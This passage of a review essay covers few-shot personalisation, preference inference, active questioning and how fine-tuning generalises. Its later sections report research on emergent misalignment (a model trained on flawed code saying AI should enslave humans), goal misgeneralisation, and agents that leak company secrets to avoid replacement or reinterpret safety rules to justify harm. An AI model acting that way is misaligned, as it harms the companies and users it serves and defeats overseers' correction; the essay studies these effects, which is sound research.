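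A single description also commits the model to one interpretation. *HyperTrace*, by Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), keeps five hypotheses about the user at once, such as "prefers concise implementation details" and "prefers broad explanations". Each time the user picks an answer, a language model estimates how probable that choice was under each hypothesis, and the method updates the hypotheses' weights by Bayes' rule. It also merges hypotheses that become too similar and adds new ones in the freed places, so that it doesn't settle on one interpretation too early.

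Shen and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 on 50 real users from PRISM, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers, and 50 simulated users from a second benchmark, PersonaMem-v2. The table shows how often each method predicted the user's next choice after more than 20 rounds.

| What GPT-5 had to work with | PRISM | PersonaMem-v2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The five most recent rounds | 52% | 29% |
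| The five most similar past rounds | 47% | 28% |
| A running summary of the user's preferences | 54% | 30% |
| Five weighted hypotheses | 61% | 38% |

Models did better when they kept several explanations open than when they worked from raw examples or a single summary. Even with more than 20 rounds of evidence, a strong model got almost two in five of the real users' choices wrong. Some of those errors are unavoidable, because people don't always repeat their own choices.

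### What the first eight examples add

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, measured the effect of one, two, four and eight examples. Their method, LatentPersonal, learns from many users a small set of adjustments to a model's weights. A short list of numbers z, which a separate network works out from a new user's examples, sets how strongly each adjustment applies:

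change in weights = B · diag(z) · A.

All users share the matrices A and B, so only z is specific to each user. The table compares this method with plain prompting on two benchmarks, using a score for how well the answers' content fits the user. The last column gives the win rates for few-shot preference optimisation in Singh and colleagues' tests with simulated users.

| Examples | HiCUPID: prompting | HiCUPID: LatentPersonal | PRISM: prompting | PRISM: LatentPersonal | Few-shot preference optimisation |
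| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.57 | – | 4.18 | – | – |
| 1 | 3.85 | 5.95 | 4.11 | 4.28 | 65.7% |
| 2 | 4.25 | 5.92 | 4.71 | 4.82 | 69.3% |
| 4 | 4.64 | 5.94 | 4.82 | 5.30 | 72.1% |
| 8 | 5.52 | 6.24 | 5.84 | 5.79 | 82.6% |

More examples from the same person generally helped, though the comparison between raters in Lowmanstone and colleagues' study might suggest otherwise. With plain prompting, the first example did little and slightly lowered the score on PRISM, while going from four examples to eight raised the PRISM score by a full point.

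On HiCUPID, which tests whether an assistant uses what it has learned about someone in earlier conversations, LatentPersonal gained 2.38 points from one example and only 0.29 from the next seven. One conversation can't reveal that much about a person, and ordinary fine-tuning reached 5.57 with a single example, so much of the gain probably comes from learning the kind of answer that scores well on the benchmark. Chen and colleagues found that a user's own z worked better than another user's or the average, so some of the adaptation is personal. On PRISM, where the preferences come from real people, LatentPersonal's advantage over prompting was small with one example and gone by eight.

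### A prior over kinds of people

A model that has trained on many users brings two priors to Ana's labels. The first concerns the word, and makes swearing rude and courtesy polite. The second concerns people. It tells the model which preferences tend to go together, so that a few labels can reveal what kind of person Ana is and the model can fill in the rest. In Bayesian terms, the prior for a concept h becomes an average over kinds of people k:

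P(h) = Σ P(h | k) P(k).

This is why such methods can do well with so few examples. Eight choices between two answers give at most eight bits of information, enough to pick out one of 256 equally likely kinds of people. That is useful mainly if most people are close to one of those kinds.

Suppose 95 percent of a system's training users who found long emails rude also objected to swearing, because they were strict about everything. The other 5 percent, like Ana, minded length but not swearing. When Ana labels two long, courteous emails "rude", the system correctly infers that she minds length, but also infers, at odds of 19 to 1, that she minds swearing. It would then flag "Where the hell is slide 4?" with more confidence than before it had any of her labels.

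Ana can correct this by labelling messages that contain swearing. If we again assume that one label in ten is mistaken, each "not rude" label on such a message multiplies the odds that she is her own type rather than the strict type by 9. After one label, the strict type is still about twice as probable as Ana's, but after two, Ana's type has a probability of 81 percent. A strict user would have needed no labels on swearing. If only one in 10,000 of the training users who minded length had shared Ana's view, she would need five labels. If none had, and the system had learned to rule the combination out, no number of labels would be enough.

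The way researchers create simulated users for training can make unusual people even rarer in the data. Singh and colleagues regenerated their data when simulated users disagreed too much, because a model learns to transfer knowledge between users more easily when they have something in common. This makes sense for the average user, but it removes the sharpest disagreements. Similarly, when Tang and colleagues left whole subjects of disagreement out of training, their model had trouble with people who differed over politics or family.

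Language models have assumptions about kinds of people even without such training. Sarumi and colleagues asked Llama 2 13B, now an old model, to label tweets about Brexit for hate speech as each of six human annotators, described by traits such as religion and migrant background. The annotators' own labels had an agreement score of 0.35, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's labels scored between 0.58 and 0.81, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed, so its six characters were far more alike than the people they stood for. The Arbitrary Preference Mapping benchmark uses random preferences, which is one way to stop a system from scoring well by relying on such assumptions.

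An average score can hide the damage. Suppose personalisation raises accuracy from 80 to 90 percent for 95 of 100 users, and lowers it from 80 to 60 percent for the five who resemble Ana. The average still rises to 88.5 percent. To find out whether personalisation makes a model less accurate for people like Ana, researchers would have to report results separately for users whose preferences rarely occur together in the training data. They would first have to check that those users give the same answers when asked again.

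## Do rules and questions convey a concept better than examples?

A system trained on strict users may assume that Ana minds swearing, and she would need at least two labels to correct it. She could instead write "I don't mind swearing", which covers every message with a swear word in it, including kinds she would never have thought to label. She can also tell the model that an email is rude if it wastes the reader's time, and let it ask her questions, such as whether six paragraphs from a grieving colleague are rude.

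The model has to interpret a definition too. It must judge which emails waste Ana's time, and it will rely on its default reading of those words. Giving a definition works best if Ana can replace the one word she uses unusually with several words she uses the way everyone else does.

### When telling works better than showing

In *Show or tell?* (2023), Sumers, Ho and colleagues had pairs of people play a game in which some shapes earned a point and others lost one. There were eight kinds of shape, which differed in colour, outline and fill, and a shape's value depended on one of these features or on a combination. The teacher could see the values, and the learner had to collect the right shapes. Some teachers sent the learner text messages, while others played the round themselves as the learner watched.

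After ten rounds, the learners in 208 pairs stated the value of each kind of object. Those who had received messages got more values right than those who had watched demonstrations, and their advantage was larger when the rule was more complex. Learners who had watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a rule that was too simple, although this effect was weak. If a teacher collects mostly triangles, a learner may conclude that all triangles are good and nothing else is.

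In a second experiment with 284 pairs, some teachers could see where the valuable objects were but not their colour, outline or fill. They had to write messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative", and their learners did much worse. Hiding the features hardly affected teaching by demonstration, because most of those teachers just played as well as they could. Language worked better than demonstration only when teachers could name the features that mattered. If Ana gets irritated by certain emails but can't say why, she is like a teacher who can't see the features, and labels may suit her better.

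People who can name the right features may still leave something out. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compared teaching by chat message with teaching by demonstration. Many teachers using chat told learners right away to collect pink circles but mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless. Ana might similarly describe the long emails she dislikes and forget to say that swearing is fine.

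Moskvichev and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching categories via examples and explanations*, found that words and examples taught visual categories equally well when teachers could produce as much material as they liked, but words were more reliable when they could produce only a little. Using both worked best, which suggests that Ana should add a sentence or two to her ten labels.

### Building a filter from labels, rules or prompts

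Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 people with no programming experience to build filters for YouTube comments about gun control. Each person first marked 100 comments "keep" or "remove" for testing the filters. They then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools. One learned from comments they labelled, one applied keyword rules they wrote, and one passed their written descriptions of unwanted comments to GPT-4. The table compares the GPT-4 prompts with the other two tools, in percentage points.

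| | Prompts compared with labels | Prompts compared with rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of unwanted comments removed (recall) | +20.5 | +23.2 |
| Share of removed comments that were unwanted (precision) | +7.4, not significant | −2.3, not significant |
| Share of all comments sorted correctly (accuracy) | −0.3, not significant | +0.1, not significant |

Prompts caught more unwanted comments than labels did, but they didn't make fewer mistakes overall. People wanted to remove about 35 of their 100 comments, so the prompts' higher recall means they caught roughly seven more. Since accuracy was the same, the prompts must also have removed about seven more comments that people wanted to keep. Which tool is better therefore depends on whether the user is more bothered by seeing unwanted comments or by losing ones they wanted to keep.

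The comparison is also partly between two models. The labels trained a small, simple classifier, while the prompts went to GPT-4, which had already learned far more about language. GPT-4 might have done better than the classifier with the same labels.

On average, prompts came within 5 percent of their best combined score for precision and recall in the first five minutes, and improved little after that. Participants who wanted finer distinctions often pasted misclassified comments into their prompts, in effect going back to examples. This didn't always work, and one participant complained that the filter still let through a comment they had pasted in as unwanted.

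Participants did not clearly prefer any of the three tools. Those who knew what they disliked only when they saw it found labelling easiest. Participants found prompts easiest for clear, general preferences, and keyword rules easiest for specific topics, such as news of a particular bombing. Labelling frustrated people who already had a criterion in mind. One wanted to remove calls for violence but couldn't find any to label, and another worried that if every comment they removed mentioned Texas, the model would learn to remove comments about Texas.

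### Turning answers into a description

*BYOC* (Bohra, Verkes and colleagues, 2023) used a task close to Ana's. Thirty people sorted their own email into important and unimportant. Each person labelled ten training emails, explained each label and answered three questions from GPT-3.5 about each email. After every email, the model revised a written description of the two categories, and the user could edit the final version. GPT-4 then sorted ten test emails for each person.

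| What GPT-4 had in its prompt | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The user's own description | 66.7% |
| The same, with long emails summarised | 71.0% |
| The same, plus labelled emails | 74.7% |
| The same, plus the user's explanations | 74.7% |
| The same, plus the questions and answers | 76.7% |
| The description written by user and model together | 90.0% |

About 36 percent of the emails were important, so a filter that called everything unimportant would have been right about 64 percent of the time. The users' own descriptions were barely better than that. Labels helped a little, explanations added nothing and the answers to the questions added two points. Condensing all this material into a description added another 13 points. The prompt with the questions and answers drew on the same training session, so most of that gain probably reflects the form of the information rather than its amount,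 though the users' edits may account for some of it.

Users said the questions reminded them of kinds of email they had forgotten to mention. But they labelled the test emails after building the classifier, so the questions may also have changed what they counted as important. Someone who has just approved a written description may label new emails to fit it, which would favour the description over the other methods. Asking the same people to label the emails again a month later would show how much of the 90 percent lasts.

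A user can also help improve an existing filter. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) compares a fully automatic method, which rewrites a prompt to fit the user's labels, with one the user steers. Its tool groups a filter's mistakes by likely cause. The user chooses which to fix, corrects the model's explanation of what went wrong and picks one of several suggested edits. In a test with 16 people, the steered filters ended at 63.8 percent accuracy and the automatic ones at 63.0 percent, which is not a meaningful difference.

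All 16 nevertheless preferred to steer, which they found fairly demanding. One reason was that they could change their minds, while the automatic method kept fitting labels they no longer agreed with. Participants had labelled the test comments before they began refining their filters, so a filter that followed someone's revised view could have scored lower as a result. The researchers also gave a version of the tool to ten YouTube creators for three weeks. All ten built filters with it, and six were still using it afterwards or wanted to.

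### Definitions can grow without improving

When Ana finds a message that her definition misclassifies, she can add an exception. Philosophers have long worked this way, proposing a definition, looking for a counterexample and repairing the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models do this for 20 ordinary concepts, such as "friend", "game" and "to lie". One copy of a model proposed counterexamples and another repaired the definition, for up to 50 rounds.

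The first rounds were often useful. One definition of a game was "an activity done for fun", and a model produced the counterexample of poker, which is still a game when a stressed professional plays it without enjoyment. But accuracy, as rated by Claude Opus 4.5, stopped improving after two rounds. Over 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, and the share of counterexamples that Claude judged valid fell from 48 to 9 percent. Both percentages are probably too high, because on a sample of 60 counterexamples, Claude accepted 60 percent, while five human judges with training in philosophy accepted 32 percent on average.

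Revising a definition to answer an invalid counterexample does harm, because it adds a clause for a problem that doesn't exist. One definition required neighbours to live close together, and a model gave the counterexample that a rural family's nearest neighbour may be two miles away. The judges rejected this because two miles can be close in the countryside.

Drucker and Mahowald did not have people play the same game, so the decline may not be peculiar to models. Ana also has an advantage over the models, because she can reject a counterexample that misrepresents her concept. She could still end up with a list of special cases that doesn't help with new cases. Bohra and colleagues saw something similar when sorting academic abstracts by topic. Accuracy was 63.2 percent with descriptions written by GPT-4 and 74.8 percent with those by the weaker GPT-3.5, apparently because GPT-4's were longer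 and too closely tied to the training examples.

### Working back from labels to a rule

If someone could read Ana's labels and write a rule that sorted new messages as she would, the labels would have conveyed her concept. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, built a test of this kind for pairs of language models:

1. A sender model receives a prompt describing a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and labels a set of texts "yes" or "no".
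2. A receiver model sees the texts and labels but not the prompt. It writes a new prompt that could have produced those labels.
3. The sender labels new texts with each of the two prompts, and the researchers compare the results.

They measured the match by mutual information, which is the amount that one set of labels reveals about the other:

I(m; m′) = H(m) − H(m | m′).

Here m and m′ are the labels from the original and the reconstructed prompt. H(m) is the uncertainty about m in bits, and H(m | m′) is the uncertainty left once m′ is known. The result is zero if the two sets of labels are unrelated, and at most one bit per text. For comparison, the researchers also planted simple rules that a computer can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

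They ran the test on 1,270 criteria from fields such as humour, peer review and news, using 14 open models with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters. They then looked at how the match changed as the models became more capable.

| Criteria | How the match changes with more capable models | Typical content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 321 | Levels off, but not clearly below the planted rules | Local patterns, such as a set-up and punchline |
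| 884 | Still improving among the best of the 14 models | The structure of a whole text, such as a consistent fictional world |
| 65 | Levels off clearly below the planted rules | Identity and social groups, such as a community's in-jokes |

Most criteria therefore passed between models or may do so in future. The 884 are less certain than the 321 because their curves are still rising, and we can't tell where they will level off. The boundaries between the groups are also approximate, and the researchers were less than 60 percent confident in the group they assigned to 163 of the criteria.

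Giving the receiver 90 labels instead of 30 did not improve results on the 65 criteria, and even GPT-5.6, a far stronger model than the 14, left all 65 below the planted rules. Yet people don't necessarily find these criteria obscure. Spangher and colleagues found published measurements of human agreement for 37 of them, and people agreed moderately or strongly on 28. Among the criteria outside the 65 with such measurements, people agreed poorly on 53 percent. The criteria that are hard to pass between models are evidently different from the ones people disagree about.

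Adding examples to a definition made almost no difference. For 449 criteria, the researchers put four labelled texts into the sender's prompt alongside the definition. The match improved by an average of 0.006 bits for the two larger models and worsened slightly for three smaller ones. In a related test, the larger models had reached about 0.04 bits without examples. If half the labels are "yes" and errors are equally common in both directions, 0.04 bits means that about 62 percent of the labels match, and another 0.006 bits adds less than one percentage point. Each of the larger models improved noticeably on just over 40 criteria, but only four criteria improved noticeably for both, about as many as chance would produce.

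This is weaker evidence against teaching by example than it looks, because the four texts carried the sender's own labels, which mostly matched how the model would have sorted them anyway. It is as if Ana illustrated her definition only with messages that the model already sorts as she does, which would be unlikely to help much. Her diagnostic cases contain information that the sender's labels lacked.

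The result for 90 labels is more relevant to her, because in that test the receiver had to learn from labels. But the teacher was a model following a written prompt, so the result is only indirect evidence about a person who may never have put their concept into words. The receiver also had to express what it learned as a prompt, and the match got worse when Spangher and colleagues let it include examples in that prompt.

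### Choosing what to ask

Ana has been choosing her own examples so far. In active learning, the model chooses the cases and the person labels them. A good question is one whose answer the model can't predict, because a predictable answer rules out very little. If each concept gives a definite answer, and p is the combined probability of the concepts that would make a message rude, then the expected information from asking about it is

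H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This is largest, at one bit, when p is one half, so the best question splits the remaining probability evenly.

Suppose the only message Ana has labelled is the one with six warm paragraphs, which she called "rude", and the model has four possible explanations. It assigns a probability of 40 percent to "wastes the reader's time", 30 percent to "runs to more than two paragraphs", 20 percent to "wastes time or contains swearing" and 10 percent to "leaves the request until the last line". The table shows what the model could learn by asking about four other messages.

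| Message to ask about | Explanations that make it rude | Probability of "rude" | Expected information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Got it, thanks. Tuesday works." | None | 0% | 0 bits |
| A one-line reply with a swear word | Swearing | 20% | 0.72 bits |
| An eight-paragraph contract summary that Ana asked for | Length | 30% | 0.88 bits |
| The same summary with a swear word in it | Length, swearing | 50% | 1 bit |

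The model should ask Ana about the summary with the swear word. If she says it isn't rude, that rules out two of the four explanations. If one answer in ten is wrong, even a perfectly balanced yes-or-no question gives only about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if every answer is right.

The calculation covers only the explanations the model is considering, and it depends on how sure the model is of them. If the model starts with million-to-one odds in favour of the default reading, it is almost certain that Ana will call the slide 4 message rude. The expected information from asking is then about 0.00002 bits, so the question seems pointless, even though Ana's actual answer would surprise the model and count against the default. A strong prior makes Ana's labels less persuasive and the model less likely to ask for the ones that would help.

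One way around this is to compare two models. Khani and Ribeiro (2023), in *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models*, describe CoAlign, a system that trains a small "local" model only on one user's examples for a concept. A second, "global" model also learns from the original training data and from other users' concepts. A language model writes new cases, and the system asks the user about the ones where the two models disagree. Each answer corrects whichever model was wrong. In Ana's case, the global model would start with the default reading, so many of the questions would be about diagnostic cases.

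Khani and Ribeiro tested CoAlign with misleading starting examples. Every review that mentioned "battery life" was positive and every one that mentioned "my skin" was negative, so a model could score well by identifying the product and ignoring the opinion. A model trained on more reviews of this kind got 80.7 percent right on a fair mix of battery and skin reviews, slightly less than before the training. With the same number of examples, CoAlign reached 94.5 percent. A more accurate model stood in for the user and supplied the labels.

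The advantage was much smaller when CoAlign had to choose from existing texts. On a logic task it reached 91.9 percent, compared with 91.6 percent for a standard method that selects the cases a single model is least sure of, and 89.6 percent for random choice. Writing new cases seems most useful when the user's first examples share an accidental feature, for instance if Ana's examples of rude messages all came from the same colleague.

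Four people also tried CoAlign on their own concepts. After five to seven rounds, all of them reached cases they couldn't decide themselves, apparently because the questions were now about the edge of the concept.

### Getting a model to ask

A language model can ask people general questions as well as questions about single cases. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for five minutes and then predict their answers to new cases. They divided 388 participants among several methods and three topics: which articles they would read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. Depending on the method, GPT-4 invented cases for people to judge, asked general yes/no questions, or asked open-ended questions.

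These conversations were often more informative than a paragraph the person wrote or a set of labels, and people found that they took no more effort. But the researchers compared questions with labelling only for articles, so the results on stealing bread show only that questions can do better than a written description. GPT-4 was also simply prompted to ask informative questions, and did not calculate how well each one would split the possibilities.

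Models rarely ask questions on their own. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduced VagueBench, a benchmark made by removing information from 250 complete requests to a commercial assistant. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points might become "Help me work on this article". Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a question in response to fewer than 11 percent of the vague requests. Larger models were not consistently better.

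| Qwen3.5-27B | Asks when the request is very vague | Asks when the request is complete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With an instruction to ask questions | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| After training | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The instruction made the model ask more often, but it asked almost as often when nothing was missing. The training rewarded each question for the hidden details it uncovered and for how much it improved the final answer, so the model learned when a question was worthwhile. After training, its final answers also covered the missing details much better. A simulated user answered from a fixed list of details whenever a question matched one of them. Real people may give partial answers or change their minds, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

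Ana's request also differs from those in VagueBench because nothing in it is obviously missing. "Sort my email by rudeness" gives a task and a familiar criterion, so a model trained to notice missing details could reasonably start sorting. It would have to check what she means by "rudeness" to discover that her meaning is unusual, perhaps by showing her the slide 4 message and asking whether she minds it.

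## What decides how examples generalise to cases nobody showed?

However Ana teaches the model, most of the email it sorts will differ from anything she labelled or described. Suppose all the time-wasting messages among her examples came from outside her company, and all the others came from inside. "Wastes the reader's time" and "comes from an outsider" then fit her labels equally well, so the model could learn either one and still sort her examples correctly. She won't find out which it learned until it sorts a message where the two give different answers, such as six needless paragraphs from a colleague about a meeting.

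The same thing can happen when a system learns a goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained the agent by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to a reward. Only the coin gave a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

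They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded. The reward was correct, but in training "get the coin" and "go right" always earned the same score, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

A second experiment shows more directly that something other than the examples affects how a model generalises. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they tested it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time. Nothing in its training favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from which features its network picks up most easily. In this sense the agent had a prior, even though it had never been trained on text.

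More varied training can separate the two goals. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20 percent of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. But the amount of variety needed depends on the task. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it kept relying on the location until they spread the cheese over quite a large area.

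### Narrow training can have broad effects

A language model already has concepts of good and bad conduct, and narrow examples can bring out one that is much broader than the examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 percent of its answers were harmful or malicious, and in some it said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent. They call the effect emergent misalignment.

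"Writes flawed code" and "harms the user" both fit the 6,000 examples. A control experiment used the same flawed code but had the user ask for it, for instance to teach a class, and the broad effect did not appear. Since the code was identical, the difference must come from what the exchange implied about the assistant's motives. Resemblance to the examples also mattered, as harmful answers became more common when the researchers asked for answers formatted as code.

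Even harmless examples can change a model's answers on subjects they don't cover. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions, answered in dry academic prose from a free-market standpoint. The model's answers on criminal justice and the environment also moved to the right. Training on left-leaning answers to the same questions moved the model's answers to the left. A hundred conversations expressing a taste for country music also moved its political answers to the right. In 2025, some of Betley's team found that training a model on outdated bird names made it behave as if it were living in the 19th century.

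Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples into a prompt. The model's answers shifted in the same direction but much less. They interpret this as a sign that fine-tuning amplifies the effect, but the comparison is uneven because the fine-tuned models had seen many more than five examples, each of them four times.

It is also unclear how much of the change is a coherent ideology. When asked leading questions, the model trained on free-market economics scored 0.28 for extreme right-wing content, up from 0.09 before training, but its score for extreme left-wing content also rose, from 0.11 to 0.31. That would not happen if the model had simply become conservative, so part of the change may be a greater willingness to go along with whatever the question suggests.

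### How far a learned behaviour spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found some regularity in these effects. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on that subject and on others, such as home repairs. The two rates approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) = α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject),

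where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe answers to 50 percent of medical questions would then give them to about 31 percent of questions on home repairs, and one at 90 percent would reach about 61 percent.

For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted all five models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so the behaviour spread less only if the model also learned it less well. Training only certain layers, the successive stages of a network's processing, changed the slope. For medicine and home repairs, training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, and training only the last three gave 0.37. But the choice of layers made little difference to excessive flattery, which spread to new subjects almost completely either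 way. The line predicted unsafe advice only moderately well in a model that hadn't been used to fit it, with a median R² of 0.67.

The setting in which a model learns a habit also affects where the habit appears. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 models, each with one of 15 standing instructions at the top of every example. OpenAI had found that a chatbot rewarded for metaphors about creatures while playing a nerdy character also used them in other conversations. In one test, Zhao, Wu and colleagues taught models to mention goblins. Models that learned the habit under "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned goblins under other instructions, while some that learned it in a more unusual role mostly kept it to that role.

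Zhao and colleagues measured how far each instruction moved a model's internal activity from its usual state. The further it moved, the more a behaviour learned under that instruction stayed limited to it, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. They then reduced this distance by training a model to answer the same way with a playful instruction as without it. Behaviours the model later learned under that instruction spread further than before. This is better evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed the distance themselves.

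The prior also affects which questions will get bad answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on a set of questions before narrow fine-tuning. The recordings predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation in how harmless the answers would be afterwards. The training data matters too, because the same model went wrong on different questions after training on different data.

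### Changing the prior before showing the examples

If the prior determines which concept a model learns when several fit the same examples, developers could try to change the prior before training on the examples. One way is midtraining, which trains a model on documents after pretraining and before fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using documents about a model spec, which describes how the model should behave and why.

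In one experiment, researchers wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec based these preferences on a liking for affordable things, and the other on a liking for American things. The researchers generated a varied collection of documents about each spec and trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each collection. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on conversations that expressed the cheese preferences.

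The first copy went on to favour affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The fine-tuning had covered none of these subjects.

Bayes' rule gives a simple account of this. Both values predict the cheese conversations equally well, so adding more of them doesn't change the odds the documents set between "affordable" and "American". The conversations did favour both values over having no general preference. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations applied the values less often.

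Li and colleagues then tried the method on misconduct by AI agents. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company secrets. The spec explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges in ordinary conversation, so they looked nothing like the test. The table shows how often two models misbehaved.

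| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining and fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Midtraining also cut the number of examples needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the kind of example. For Qwen3, however, this advantage disappeared when the researchers used up to 80,000 examples with written reasoning. Enough good examples could apparently match midtraining in that case, although misconduct was by then so close to zero that the test could no longer distinguish the two methods.

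They also compared a spec containing only five rules with two others that added either reasons for each rule or detailed subrules. Both additions reduced misconduct, but reasons were better at preventing models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5's rate of doing this was 20 percent with the rules alone, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with reasons.

### When a few examples contradict the prior

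Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the later examples are less helpful in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to ships' crews. They trained one group of models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, a set of rules on qualifications and taking turns that never mentions cost. They trained another group on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

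All the models then learned the job from 8,192 examples. In the first version, every example was ambiguous because the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. In the second version, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2 percent) with ones in which the two crews differed and the dispatcher chose against the motive from the documents. The table shows how the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, behaved in new cases where it had to choose between the charter and the lowest price.

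| Fine-tuning examples | Followed the charter, after charter documents | Chose the cheapest crew, after profit documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ambiguous | 90% | 92% |
| 2 percent contrary | 13% | 46% |

The first row supports Li and colleagues' result, because the documents determined how models interpreted ambiguous examples. In the second row, 164 examples outweighed documents totalling 190 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). More midtraining helped only slightly, and the examples swayed two smaller models just as easily.

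The model that now followed the charter 13 percent of the time could still recite it, and its answers expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often as those of the model that followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Checking the training by asking the model about its principles would have missed the difference.

The result is less surprising than the 2 percent figure makes it sound. Only the 164 examples in that 2 percent gave any evidence about which motive was right, and they all supported the same one. For an ideal learner that expects one example in ten to be a mistake, 164 contrary examples multiply the odds against the charter by about 10^156, which would outweigh any reasonable prior. On this view, the models were right to change their behaviour, and it is slightly odd that the one trained on profit documents still chose the cheapest crew almost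 half the time.

This is still a serious problem for developers. A dataset with mistakes in only 2 percent of its examples may look clean, but if those are the only examples that distinguish two motives, they can determine which motive the model learns.

Bayes' rule with two competing motives doesn't explain everything. In another version, 10 percent of the examples favoured the charter, 10 percent favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous. The evidence on each side should then cancel out and leave the decision to the documents, but most of the documents' influence disappeared. The models may have learned a third concept, weighing the charter against the cost. A further test fits this explanation. The charter model trained only on ambiguous examples followed the charter however much more its crew cost, but when 2 percent of the training examples were contrary, it did so less often as the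 extra cost rose.

### Rules that no example demonstrated

Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could teach rules that the examples left out. Seven clauses of the charter could decide which crew got a run. The documents covered all seven, but the fine-tuning examples depended on only five. This time the examples followed the charter even when a cheaper option was available, so it was clear that the charter, not cost, was the reason for the choice. Models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, whether or not they had read the documents.

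The models learned the other two clauses much less well. The documents raised the rate of correct choices on those clauses from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26 to 37 percent in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains were smaller when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses and left only descriptions. The smaller gains matter because the main attraction of midtraining is that it might teach conduct nobody can demonstrate.

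The type of training that follows also matters. With another Gemma model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model then learned from ambiguous demonstrations, but by only 8 points when it learned the same task by reinforcement learning. A version that reasoned before answering often mentioned the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. These results come from one invented setting, mostly with a single training run per condition, and the researchers acknowledge that AI companies may have more effective methods.

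They repeated the cheese experiment on six models as well. Documents about American values might make a model more pro-American by themselves, whatever it learns about cheese. To show that they changed what the cheese examples taught, the combination has to do more than its two parts:

T(both) − T(fine-tuning only) − T(midtraining only) + T(neither) > 0,

where T is how strongly the model shows the value in question. With two values and six models, there were twelve tests. Six gave a clearly positive result, one was borderline and five showed no clear effect. The Llama model showed the effect for American values but not for affordability. The original finding therefore seems to be real but unreliable, although this was only an approximate reproduction, with one training run per condition where Li and colleagues had used four.

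Baines and colleagues added contrary examples to the training against agents' misconduct. Without these examples, Qwen2.5 misbehaved 6 percent of the time after midtraining and fine-tuning. With 2 percent contrary examples, it misbehaved 31 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for a model that had the same fine-tuning but no midtraining. With 20 percent, the midtrained model misbehaved as often as it had before any of this training.

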